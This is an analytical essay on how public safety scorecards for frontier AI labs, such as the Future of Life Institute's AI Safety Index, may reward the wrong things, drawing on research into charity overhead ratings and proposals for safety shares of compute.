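# How safety scorecards for AI labs can reward the wrong things

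## What AI lab safety scorecards measure

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. A lab safety scorecard compares several of these companies on a fixed set of indicators and usually gives each a total score or letter grade. An indicator is a single item to be judged, such as whether outside experts tested a model before its release. The rating body chooses the indicators and publishes the results. So far, rating bodies have been nonprofits, a university centre and, in one case, a single researcher.

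Scorecard publishers hope that a public grade will push labs to do better. Charity raters had a similar hope when they judged charities by the overhead ratio, which is administrative and fundraising costs divided by total expenses. The evidence suggests that some charities responded by cutting capacity they needed and others by misreporting their costs, which led funders to expect even lower overhead. Researchers call this loop the nonprofit starvation cycle.

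Research findings about charities apply to AI labs only by analogy, and some may not apply at all. The overhead ratio is a single financial figure that a charity calculates from its own accounts. Today's lab scorecards rest mostly on experts' judgement of what labs disclose and of how their models perform on tests, so a lab can't raise its grade just by moving a cost from one line of its accounts to another.

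### Why outsiders grade labs

A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but can't tell from using it whether the lab checked it for help with biological weapons, or who at the lab had the power to stop the release. Labs publish a good deal about this in system cards, which describe the tests run on a particular model, and in safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But these documents are long, each lab uses its own terms, and few people outside the field will read several of them side by side. The rating body reads and compares them on the public's behalf.

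*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes who might use the results of such an evaluation. Regulators can compare a lab's framework with what the law requires, investors can estimate their exposure to AI risk, and businesses that build products on a model can see what liabilities they may inherit. Campaigners can cite a poor grade when they ask for new rules. The paper argues that labs respond most to public evaluation where their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. It also argues that, reputation aside, competitors find it harder to call a measure impractical once one lab has committed to it.

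Regulators have a growing reason to read safety frameworks closely. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish them and allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, announced the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) as a way for ordinary people to see how seriously each lab takes safety. He also hoped that the labs' executives would come to treat the index as universities treat the U.S. News rankings, the annual league table of American colleges, according to IEEE Spectrum's article on the launch, "Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety" (13 December 2024). The comparison also points to a risk, because universities have worked hard to climb that table, sometimes by means other than better teaching.

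### The AI Safety Index, step by step

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It published the fourth and latest edition of its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026), in July 2026.

The institute first picked the companies, starting from the 11 April 2026 leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. It also considered which companies were still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose nine: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

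The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (six indicators) covers the tests a lab actually ran on its flagship models, including tests by outsiders.
- Current harms (nine) takes in results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, along with privacy, watermarking, the lab's record of incidents and its military work.
- Safety frameworks (four) covers the published policies.
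- Existential safety (four) covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four) deals with a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (ten) runs from publishing the standing instructions a lab gives its model to the positions it takes on AI bills.

Thirty-five of the indicators come from the previous edition. The two new ones, on incidents and on military use, both belong to current harms.

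The institute's staff gathered system cards, research papers, policy documents, interviews, testimony, press reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing policy, and most of the rest were about outside testing, the lab's internal use of its own models, its safety teams and its emergency plans. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The other four did not, and it was the first time xAI had failed to respond. The institute took official statements as true because it could not verify them. Staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets, which list the facts about each company under each indicator and add background on the relevant Chinese, European and American rules.

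Seven outside reviewers grade the companies, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Each reviewer grades only the domains that suit their expertise, and gives each company one letter for the whole domain, not one for each indicator. A written scale defines the letters. A C for safety frameworks, for instance, means a basic framework that outlines risks and remedies but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance. Reviewers can weight the indicators within a domain however they like. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the total, so each domain makes up a sixth of the total whether it has four indicators or ten. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

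The Summer 2026 grades are below. The scores use the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
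| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the institute's table and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, but a C+ in one passage of the institute's text. The C fits the rest of the table better, because the institute seems to round down. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Anthropic's 2.66 is just below the 2.7 needed for a B-.

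Axios points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the panel's reviewers share its worries. Their views probably affect how low the grades are more than how the companies rank, though reviewers who fear a loss of control may also give some evidence more weight than other experts would.

Mistral releases its models as open weights, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. It argues that the index's method penalises this approach, because its customers choose the safety controls that suit them. The objection has some merit, since one indicator concerns whether a lab stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a lab that releases its weights can hardly do so. But Mistral could have published a safety framework and answered the survey while keeping its weights open, and it has done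 neither. The reviewers' evidence also lists open weights in Mistral's favour, as a form of access for outside researchers.

### Three other scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only safety frameworks. For its 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard is deliberately high, but a company that matched the best provision among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 51%.

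One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, built AI Lab Watch by collecting public information on what labs were doing about catastrophic risk and scoring it in percentages. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman explained that the original plan was to get attention, but that this no longer looked likely by the time of the launch. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) presented a rebuilt version. In it, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and to seeing the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why, in that case, there were so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would actually mean, which is a fair question about any scorecard. According to a notice Stein-Perlman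 posted on the site, it has not been maintained since September 2025.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index instead scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and how people use the products. A company could in principle score well by disclosing everything about a dangerous model. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40, and companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the project, hoped that low scores would motivate companies to improve and that the index would guide policymakers, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

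These scorecards can rank the same labs differently without either ranking being mistaken, because they count different things. SaferAI put Meta (21%) a point ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta did better with SaferAI because its framework made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's left more to the company's discretion. AI Lab Watch also gave credit for research and other documents, where Google DeepMind had more to show.

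### Inputs, processes and outcomes

Scorecard indicators come in three kinds. Input measures cover the resources a lab devotes to safety, such as the number of researchers on its safety teams. Process measures cover the lab's procedures, such as whether outside experts test a model before release. Outcome measures cover the results, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests in a standard test.

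Lab scorecards mainly measure process. SaferAI's criteria cover what a framework commits a company to do. In the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute describes only the current harms domain as being about demonstrated outcomes. At most nine of the 37 indicators therefore measure outcomes, and some of those, such as watermarking, look more like procedures. The outcome measures are also limited. The institute calls benchmark performance a floor because benchmarks miss much of the harm people report, including self-harm and wrongful deaths that families link to chatbots.

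Good outcome measures may never exist for the risks that most worry the rating bodies. Aviation became safer partly because engineers could study each crash. Some harms that people fear from advanced AI could be global or irreversible, as Stelling and colleagues note, and would leave little chance to learn from a first case. A rating body that waited for such outcomes would publish its grades too late, so it grades preparations instead.

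Lab scorecards hardly measure inputs. The closest counterpart to the charities' overhead ratio would be a safety share, the fraction of a lab's spending, staff or computing power that counts as safety work. No published lab scorecard appears to grade one. The Future of Life Institute comes nearest, by asking each lab in its survey for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on its safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or fields of research but gave no headcount. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Calculating a share would also require the size of each lab's whole technical staff.

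The institute also counts published papers on technical safety. From 2023 to May 2026 it found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the rest. This count is a poor measure of how much of a lab's effort goes into safety. So for now, the warnings from charity overhead apply to a safety share that a rating body might adopt, not to a measure already in use.

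### What a lab can do about its grade

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was chosen to measure. Suppose, for example, that before anyone publishes grades, the labs that treat whistleblowers well are also the ones that write good whistleblowing policies. The policy is then a fair sign of the treatment, and much easier to grade. Once a good grade brings some reward, even labs that will go on treating whistleblowers badly have a reason to write a good policy. As the policies improve, readers can no longer use them to tell which labs treat whistleblowers well.

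The AI Safety Index partly guards against this by using separate indicators for the quality of a lab's whistleblowing policy and for its record. Reviewers found that the two did not match at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. The gap was widest at Meta, which had a reasonable policy but was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. This is evidence that a document can be a poor guide to conduct, but not of Goodhart's law, since nothing shows that Meta wrote its policy to please a rating body.

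A lab can raise its grade in three ways. One is to improve its safety practices, as the rating body hopes it will. For example, a lab with a poor mark for outside testing could give testers earlier access and more time, then fix what they find.

A lab could also shift effort towards what the rating body counts. It might move engineers from protecting its model weights against theft, work that outsiders can barely observe, to arranging more outside tests. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what labs invest in protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it, so the neglect would not lower the lab's grade. The lab would not have lied, and safety may even have improved if the outside tests were worth more than the work they displaced, but the grade would rise whether or not safety improved.

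The third way is misreporting. The lab might describe a tester as independent when most of the tester's income comes from the lab. In the 2026 survey, the institute began asking labs to describe their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator, so a lab that wants to mislead must at least answer a direct question falsely.

Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage labs to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation. A rating body that grades the text of a commitment has to give a strong one full credit as soon as a lab publishes it. Raters can tell whether the lab has improved or only written a better document by seeing what it does when the commitment becomes hard to keep, but by then the grade may be several editions old.

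## What overhead ratings did to charities

AI labs have had public safety grades for only a few years, so we can't yet see much of how the labs respond. American charities have had their spending publicly judged for decades. Researchers have visited charities' offices, examined their tax returns and run experiments on their donors.

### The ratio and its appeal

On Form 990, the annual tax return for US nonprofits, a charity divides its expenses between programs, management and fundraising. Suppose a food charity spends $800,000 on feeding people, $120,000 on management and $80,000 on fundraising in a year. Its overhead ratio is the share spent on management and fundraising, $200,000 out of $1 million, or 20%. Its program ratio, the share it reports spending on programs, is 80%.

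Now suppose the charity wants to report 15%. It could move $50,000 from its accounts department to food. It could also leave its spending unchanged and report $50,000 of managers' pay as a program cost on its tax return. Either way, reported overhead is $150,000 out of $1 million, or 15%. If the charity instead cuts $50,000 from accounts and saves the money, its total expenses fall too, and the ratio is $150,000 out of $950,000, or 15.8%, which is slightly worse than if it had only relabeled the pay.

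Even honest charities have to make allocations of this kind. *Busting the Myths of "The Overhead Myth"* (Styron, 2021) gives the example of an executive who spends 50% of the working week on programs, 20% on management and 30% on fundraising, so half of the executive's salary counts as overhead. Outsiders have little way of checking these percentages.

The overhead ratio became popular partly because anyone could look it up. Lecy and Searing (2014), in *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, credit the organisations that opened up charities' tax data: the National Center for Charitable Statistics in 1982, the GuideStar database in 1996 and the rating site Charity Navigator in 2002. The ratio takes little work to calculate from a tax return, and it lets donors compare a food bank with an orchestra even though the two have no results in common.

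The overhead ratio does help expose some scandals. Lecy and Searing cite the Cancer Fund of America, which spent more than two thirds of its budget on fundraising, and 13 times as much on salaries for the founder's relatives as on its programs. A donor who had looked up the ratio would have had good reason not to give.

Comparing ordinary charities by overhead is less precise than it looks, because overhead varies with a charity's field and size. After allowing for size, Lecy and Searing found that human service charities reported overhead about 11 percentage points lower than arts charities. In 2003 the median ratio was about 8% for charities with $100,000 in revenue and 12.6% for those with $550,000, and it slowly declined at higher revenues. A tiny charity can look thrifty because volunteers do the administration.

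Donors may also misread the ratio. The economist Jonathan Meer points out in IZA World of Labor's *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?* that it is an average, while a donor wants to know how the charity will use the next dollar. A charity with 20% overhead has already paid its rent, so it need not spend $20 of an extra $100 gift on overhead.

### How the starvation cycle works

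*The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) brought the idea to a wide audience. Gregory and Howard worked at the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, and drew on their clients' experience, a study of four youth charities and earlier research. In their account, the cycle begins with funders, who expect a charity to cost less to run than it does. Some charities cut or under-report their overhead to meet that expectation. Their low figures then look normal, and the next charity to apply for a grant has to match them.

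Benchmarking can make this worse. The finance chief of one of the four youth charities compared its accounts with those of its peers and concluded that they were misreporting too. One peer was charging 70% of its finance director's time to programs. The four charities reported overhead of between 13% and 22%, while Gregory and Howard put the true range at 17% to 35%. A funder relying on the published figures would have expected overhead too low for any of the four to operate on.

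A charity can't easily get out of this alone. If it reports its full costs while its rivals keep reporting low ones, it looks wasteful and may lose its grants. Lecy and Searing compare this to a price war, though a price war gives customers lower prices.

Much of the pressure comes from funders' written limits on indirect costs, which are costs that a charity can't tie to a single project. None of the government contracts held by the four youth charities allowed more than 15% for these costs, and foundations typically allowed 10% to 15%. One Bridgespan client added up the staff hours spent reporting on a government grant and found that administering it took about 31% of its value, while the funder had allowed 13%. In 2016 Bridgespan analysed the costs of 20 high-performing nonprofits and found that an allowance of 10% to 20% of direct costs was too low for most of them.

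When researchers asked charities where the pressure to keep overhead low came from, 36% named government agencies, 30% donors and 24% foundations, according to Gregory and Howard. All three are funders. Raters may have influenced what these funders considered reasonable, but a charity whose contract caps indirect costs at 15% faces that pressure even if nobody rates it.

### What was missing inside nine charities

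The survey was part of the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, run by Indiana University's Center on Philanthropy and the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation. Its researchers also analysed more than 250,000 tax returns and studied nine charities in depth, with annual spending from under $1 million to over $40 million. *Getting What We Pay For* (Wing and Hager, 2004) describes what they found at the nine charities.

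Three charities were in good shape. An advocacy group had two finance staff, proper accounting and fundraising software, and a year's expenses in reserve. A health foundation and a Christian school were similarly well equipped. All three spent more than $2 million a year, and none depended on restricted funding, money that a charity may use only for purposes the funder specifies.

At a food bank that spent $500,000 a year, rain came through the roof during the interview and the chief executive got up to sweep it out. Its administrative director and grant writer each worked three days a week. A literacy agency had one copy of its accounting program, inexperienced directors of administration and fundraising, and furniture in such poor condition that movers refused to take it. At a domestic abuse agency, the person in charge of the accounts told the researchers, "I'm not an accountant, but I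 play one at work." Restricted funding made up 50% to 60% of these three charities' income.

Weak bookkeeping probably did more damage than the leaking roof that people remember. Charities without trained finance staff lost invoices and cancelled cheques, and couldn't warn their boards of financial problems. Because their donor databases were poor, they couldn't work out whom to ask for money. The literacy agency had a poor system for tracking its students and the domestic abuse agency had none for its clients, so neither could give funders basic information about results. When funders rely on overhead because they lack evidence of outcomes, holding overhead down may prevent charities from collecting that evidence.

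Gregory and Howard saw the same thing at a network of youth programs, where program staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand. They also met a chief executive who had finally got the money to hire a chief operating officer, but the staff opposed it. After years of making do, they found the idea shocking.

A study of nine charities can show how a shortage does harm, but not how common the harm is. It also can't separate the effect of low overhead from that of being small and poor. Wing and Hager themselves blame the combination of small size and restricted funding. Small size wasn't the only cause, since a $40 million organisation that drew 80% of its money from restricted public sources was struggling too. Wing and Hager also judged effectiveness by what managers could and couldn't do, without measuring whether clients at the weak charities fared worse.

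### Twenty-two years of tax returns

If the cycle operates across the whole sector, reported overhead should fall over time. Lecy and Searing tested this with a US tax authority sample of Form 990 returns from 1985 to 2007. The sample grew from about 6,000 charities to about 15,000 over that period, with larger charities over-represented. They used regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with several others at once, to compare overhead in each year with overhead in 1985 while holding constant a charity's revenue and field of work.

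Lecy and Searing found that charities' reported overhead fell by 2.6 percentage points, from 20.9% of expenses to 18.3%. For a charity with a budget of $1 million, that is about $26,000 a year, perhaps the pay of a part-time bookkeeper. Management costs fell by a fifth, from 19.1% to 15.3%, but a rise in fundraising costs from 1.8% to 3% offset part of the cut. Charities competing for donations would have reason to shift money this way, since fundraising brings in income and a better accounts department mostly doesn't.

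Average overhead could have fallen because the mix of charities filing returns changed, even if no charity had changed its behaviour. To check, Lecy and Searing used a second dataset covering nearly all charities filing returns between 1998 and 2003. They sorted the charities into bands by inflation-adjusted revenue and compared each band in 1998 with the same band in 2003. Reported overhead had fallen in most bands above $100,000.

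They also found that a smaller share of charities' total expenses went to wages for staff below executive level and to professional fees, which cover outside accountants, lawyers and fundraisers. The share spent on executives' pay rose. The shares spent on benefits and on general operating costs, such as rent, postage and travel, hardly changed.

Charities may not have made all of these changes in order to look lean. Lecy and Searing tend to interpret them that way, writing that the brunt of the cuts fell on ordinary wages and professional fees. But for this part of the analysis they did not split each item between programs and overhead. The wages of a charity's social workers are in the same line as those of its bookkeepers, so part of the fall could have come from programs. Spending can also move between lines without being cut. A charity that gives its program managers executive titles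 moves their pay from ordinary wages to executive pay, and one that hires its own accountant pays less in fees and more in wages.

The fall in overhead has the same weakness. Tax returns show only what charities reported, so a charity that sacked its finance officer looks the same as one that began charging the officer's salary to programs. Lecy and Searing assume that both happened but can't say in what proportion. The spread of office computers may also have made administration cheaper over those two decades, so some of the decline may have been a gain in efficiency.

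### When the fall happened

Critics of overhead ratings most often have Charity Navigator in mind, but it began only in 2002. Lecy and Searing's estimates for individual years show how much of the decline came earlier.

| Year | Reported overhead compared with 1985, in percentage points | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −0.9 | |
| 1993 | −1.9 | |
| 1996 | −1.4 | GuideStar founded |
| 2001 | −2.6 | |
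| 2002 | −2.9 | Charity Navigator founded |
| 2003 | −3.0 | |
| 2007 | −2.5 | |

Reported overhead had already fallen to its 2007 level by 2001. It fell slightly further in Charity Navigator's first two years, then slowly rose back. Charity Navigator therefore can't have caused most of the decline. A good part of it happened even before GuideStar gave the public easy access to tax returns.

The timing fits better with pressure that already existed from donors and grant conditions, and that the new rating sites then made easier to apply. Charity Navigator may still have had an effect, since overhead might have risen faster after 2003 without it. Earlier raters may also have contributed; CharityWatch, for one, dates from the early 1990s.

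### Whether low overhead harms the work

A charity that spends less on its office might be well run. To find out whether low overhead does damage, researchers need to measure results. Attendance is an easy measure for arts charities because museums and theatres count their visitors.

Altamimi and Liu (2022), in a paper also called *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, compared overhead with attendance at US arts and cultural nonprofits from 2008 to 2018. They found that attendance rose with overhead up to a point and fell beyond it. In an article for The Conversation, they wrote that the study covered 22,328 organisations and that the best level of overhead was 35% of the budget. Attendance declined by 9% at organisations that spent far too little on overhead, and by 30% at those that spent far too much.

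Altamimi and Liu (2019) had described the method in an earlier conference paper. Their model includes both the overhead ratio and its square. In simplified form,

attendance = *a* + *b* × ratio − *c* × ratio²,

with other characteristics of the organisation held constant. When *b* and *c* are both positive, the first term dominates at low ratios and the squared term at high ones, so the curve rises and then falls. It peaks where the ratio equals *b* / 2*c*. With data up to 2016 the peak came at 31% for total attendance, 30% for free attendance and 37% for paid.

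The peak moved by several points between the two versions, so 35% is approximate. Altamimi and Liu say they are not proposing a new benchmark, since a free program needs less marketing than one that charges admission, and a museum needs more security than most charities do. Their outcome measure, attendance, doesn't capture the quality of an exhibition, and it probably favours overhead because advertising often counts as overhead and is meant to attract visitors.

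A harder problem is that the study can't establish the direction of cause, because Altamimi and Liu observed what organisations chose to spend and did not assign budgets at random. A theatre with a hit show may use the proceeds to hire a fundraiser, and its high attendance would then explain its high overhead. The study is still the best evidence here that very low overhead goes with worse results, and it undermines any rule that less is always better. The guideline that Altamimi and Liu attribute to Charity Navigator, of no more than 25% overhead, would have marked down arts organisations at the level where attendance was highest. But the shortfall in attendance was more than three times as large at very high overhead as at very low overhead, which critics of overhead ratings seldom mention.

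### Why donors dislike overhead

The cycle depends on donors and other funders punishing high overhead, and here researchers have been able to run proper experiments. The best known is by Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy, who published it in 2014. As Uri Gneezy recounts in Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*, an education foundation wrote to 40,000 people who had given to similar causes and asked them to support a new program costing $20,000. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of 10,000:

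- The control group received a plain request.
- The seed group read that a private donor had already given $10,000.
- The match group read that the donor's $10,000 would match each new dollar given.
- The overhead-free group read that the $10,000 would cover all the overhead, so that every dollar they gave would go to the program.

The overhead-free letter raised three times as much as the plain request and twice as much as either of the others, according to IZA World of Labor, mainly because more people gave. The foundation had the same $10,000 from the private donor in the last three groups, and it had to pay the same overhead in all four. Gneezy concludes that people want to feel that their own money goes to the cause. If that is right, explaining that overhead is useful won't fully remove donors' dislike of it, because they can accept the explanation and still want someone else to pay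 for it.

Charles, Sloan and Schubert (2020), in *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?*, later tested the same question online with people who weren't students and got less clear results. Donations again fell as overhead rose when donors had to pay for it. When another donor had covered the overhead, participants still gave less to a charity with 33% overhead, but not to one with 67%. It is hard to see why covering the costs would help at 67% but not at 33%. The evidence that donors dislike overhead therefore looks stronger than the evidence for Gneezy's explanation of why they do.

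*Is "overhead" a tainted word?* (Qu and Levine Daniel, 2020) asked nearly 1,500 past donors which of two imaginary disaster charities they would give $100 to. One offered immediate relief, the other long-term rebuilding. When both had overhead of 5%, 72% of people chose immediate relief. When that charity's overhead was 26%, only 39% chose it. Adding that the money would build long-term capacity raised the figure to 48%, and leaving out the word "overhead" raised it to 55%. Rewording the description therefore recovered about half of the loss, though participants gave no real money.

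*Do donors penalize nonprofits with higher non-program costs?* (Hung, Hager and Tian, 2023) combined the results of 30 studies and found that higher overhead reduces giving overall, although a few individual studies found that charities with higher overhead received more. Donors don't react to every increase. *How High Is Too High?* reports a survey experiment in which giving to human service charities dropped substantially at 35% overhead, while giving to health charities held up until 50%. *Breaking the nonprofit starvation cycle?* (Tian, Hung and Frumkin, 2020) found that people gave significantly more to a high-overhead charity when it told them about its performance and transparency.

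Overhead ratings give charities a good reason to advertise that every donated dollar goes to the cause. Some do this by getting a few wealthy backers to pay their overhead. Lecy and Searing call the tactic misleading because these charities spend about as much on overhead as others do. It also leads donors to think that a charity can run without overhead.

### CharityWatch's defence of the ratio

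Styron, CharityWatch's executive director, thinks the critics have misdescribed overhead. They complain that donors punish charities for training staff and buying computers, but when a charity does either for its programs, the cost counts as a program expense, not as overhead. Styron is right about the accounting rules, so some of the critics' popular examples are wrong. The objection doesn't apply to what Wing and Hager found, though, because finance staff, fundraising staff and donor databases are overhead under any definition.

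Styron's better argument is that judging charities by what they achieve, which everybody would prefer, is hard to do. A charity feeding people in a war zone will reach fewer of them per dollar than one working near good roads, but may be doing more valuable work. Sorting that out takes experts and years of study. Spending even three hours on each of 10,000 charities would take 30,000 hours, or roughly 15 people working full time for a year. A large rater might manage that, but three hours is enough only for a cursory check of a charity's own claims about its impact. She also expects these claims to be easier to manipulate than financial figures, because a charity that misses its goal can redefine it.

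Overhead ratios can also help donors spot fraud. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission and 46 other agencies accused a group of telephone fundraisers of collecting more than $110 million for charities whose programs barely existed, and of keeping as much as 90 cents of each dollar. An ordinary donor has no time to investigate a caller's claims, but anyone can understand a ratio that extreme as a warning. Meer, who is otherwise critical of the ratio, agrees that it can reveal fraud in such cases.

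Americans have given about 2% of national income to charity since the middle of the last century. If that share barely changes, Styron argues, much of what one charity gains by spending more on fundraising comes at the expense of others. Donors as a group therefore have reason to object even when the spending pays off for that charity.

These are good arguments for using the ratio to screen out extreme cases, but they give much less support to ranking the charities that pass. Styron concedes that a donor who chooses one charity over another because its overhead is 21% rather than 23% has not found the better one. There is also limited evidence from GiveWell, an evaluator that studies in depth how much good a charity does. According to IZA World of Labor, the charities GiveWell recommended had somewhat higher expense ratios than those it did not recommend. Styron also says that charities can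 easily manipulate the figures on their tax returns, so a rater has to compare those figures with audited accounts before relying on them even as a screen.

### How strong each link is

The best-supported part of the starvation cycle is that donors punish high overhead, because several experiments randomly assigned people to different figures or appeals. The evidence that funders pressure charities is also fairly direct, since funders write restrictions into grants and contracts, and charities say they feel them. The pressure continued in 2025, when 81% of the nonprofits surveyed by the Nonprofit Finance Fund (2025), a lender and adviser to the sector, said raising funds to cover their full costs was a challenge.

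The strongest evidence of what charities went without comes from a handful of organisations, where researchers saw first-hand the gaps in finance staff, fundraising systems and ways of tracking clients. National figures make a wider squeeze on administration plausible, but can't establish how much of it was real. The claim that such gaps made programs worse rests on the same few cases and one correlational study of the arts.

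The loop also requires low reported figures to lead funders to expect still lower ones. Surprisingly little evidence shows that they do. Qu and Levine Daniel cite surveys in which the overhead that American donors considered reasonable fell from an average of 22% in 2012 to 19% in 2018. That decline is consistent with the loop, but reported overhead had stopped falling by 2007 in Lecy and Searing's data, so something other than charities' own figures may have changed donors' opinions.

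The raters' role is the least certain. They published the overhead ratio and told donors to look at it, and donors do respond to it. But none of the studies described here followed rated charities and similar unrated ones from before the ratings began, which a researcher would have to do to show that the ratings themselves changed how charities spent their money.

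## Choosing measures: shares of spending, staff and compute

A rating body that wanted one simple number for labs, as overhead was for charities, would probably choose the share of spending, staff or compute that goes to safety. Researchers have proposed targets for this share since 2023. OpenAI promised a share that year, and Anthropic published an estimate of its share in 2026.

### Proposals and a first disclosure

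The best-known proposal comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in final form in *Science* in May 2024. The 25 authors ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They contrast this with an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. The first figure is a share of money and the second a share of papers, so the difference between them doesn't show how far short the labs fall. The work that would count towards the third ranges from studying what happens inside a model to reducing bias and building defences against misuse, so a lab could probably count more of its existing work than the authors intended.

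The 2026 proposals mostly concern compute, the computing power that labs use to train, study and run their models. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, suggests that the US government slow the most advanced work by setting minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable.

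A forum post by ptd (2026), *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes starting the requirement when models reach a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. This is a weak basis for a target, since a reactor's building costs have little in common with a lab's use of chips, but the other figures have no better basis. Nobody has shown how much risk falls when a lab goes from 5% to 25%, or to a third. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates the effect of extra safety compute, but uses an economic model whose risk levels and 5% starting share are assumptions.

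Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't represent its whole safety effort. The caveat is correct, though it also serves Anthropic's interests. The figure covers only eight days, so a large training run that started or finished in that period could have changed it considerably.

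These percentages look comparable, but they are shares of different totals.

| Source | Safety share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least 33% | AI research and development budget |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years |
| AI Futures Project | 25% | All of a company's compute |
| Anthropic | About 6% | Research and development compute in one week |

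The AI Futures Project's proposal gives 30% of a lab's compute to research, including 25% to safety. Anthropic measured safety as a share of research compute, and by that measure the same policy gives safety 83%. Conversely, if research took 60% of a lab's compute, a 6% share of research compute would be 3.6% of the total. If a scorecard compared labs' own figures without converting them to the same base, the differences could reflect how each lab defined its share rather than how much compute it gave to safety.

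### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for this work over four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources familiar with the team's work who said it never received the promised computing power. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's budget never came close to 20%, according to Quartz. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI had dissolved the team in May 2024, as its two leaders resigned, and folded its work into wider research, Goldman (2024) wrote in Fortune,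 citing Bloomberg.

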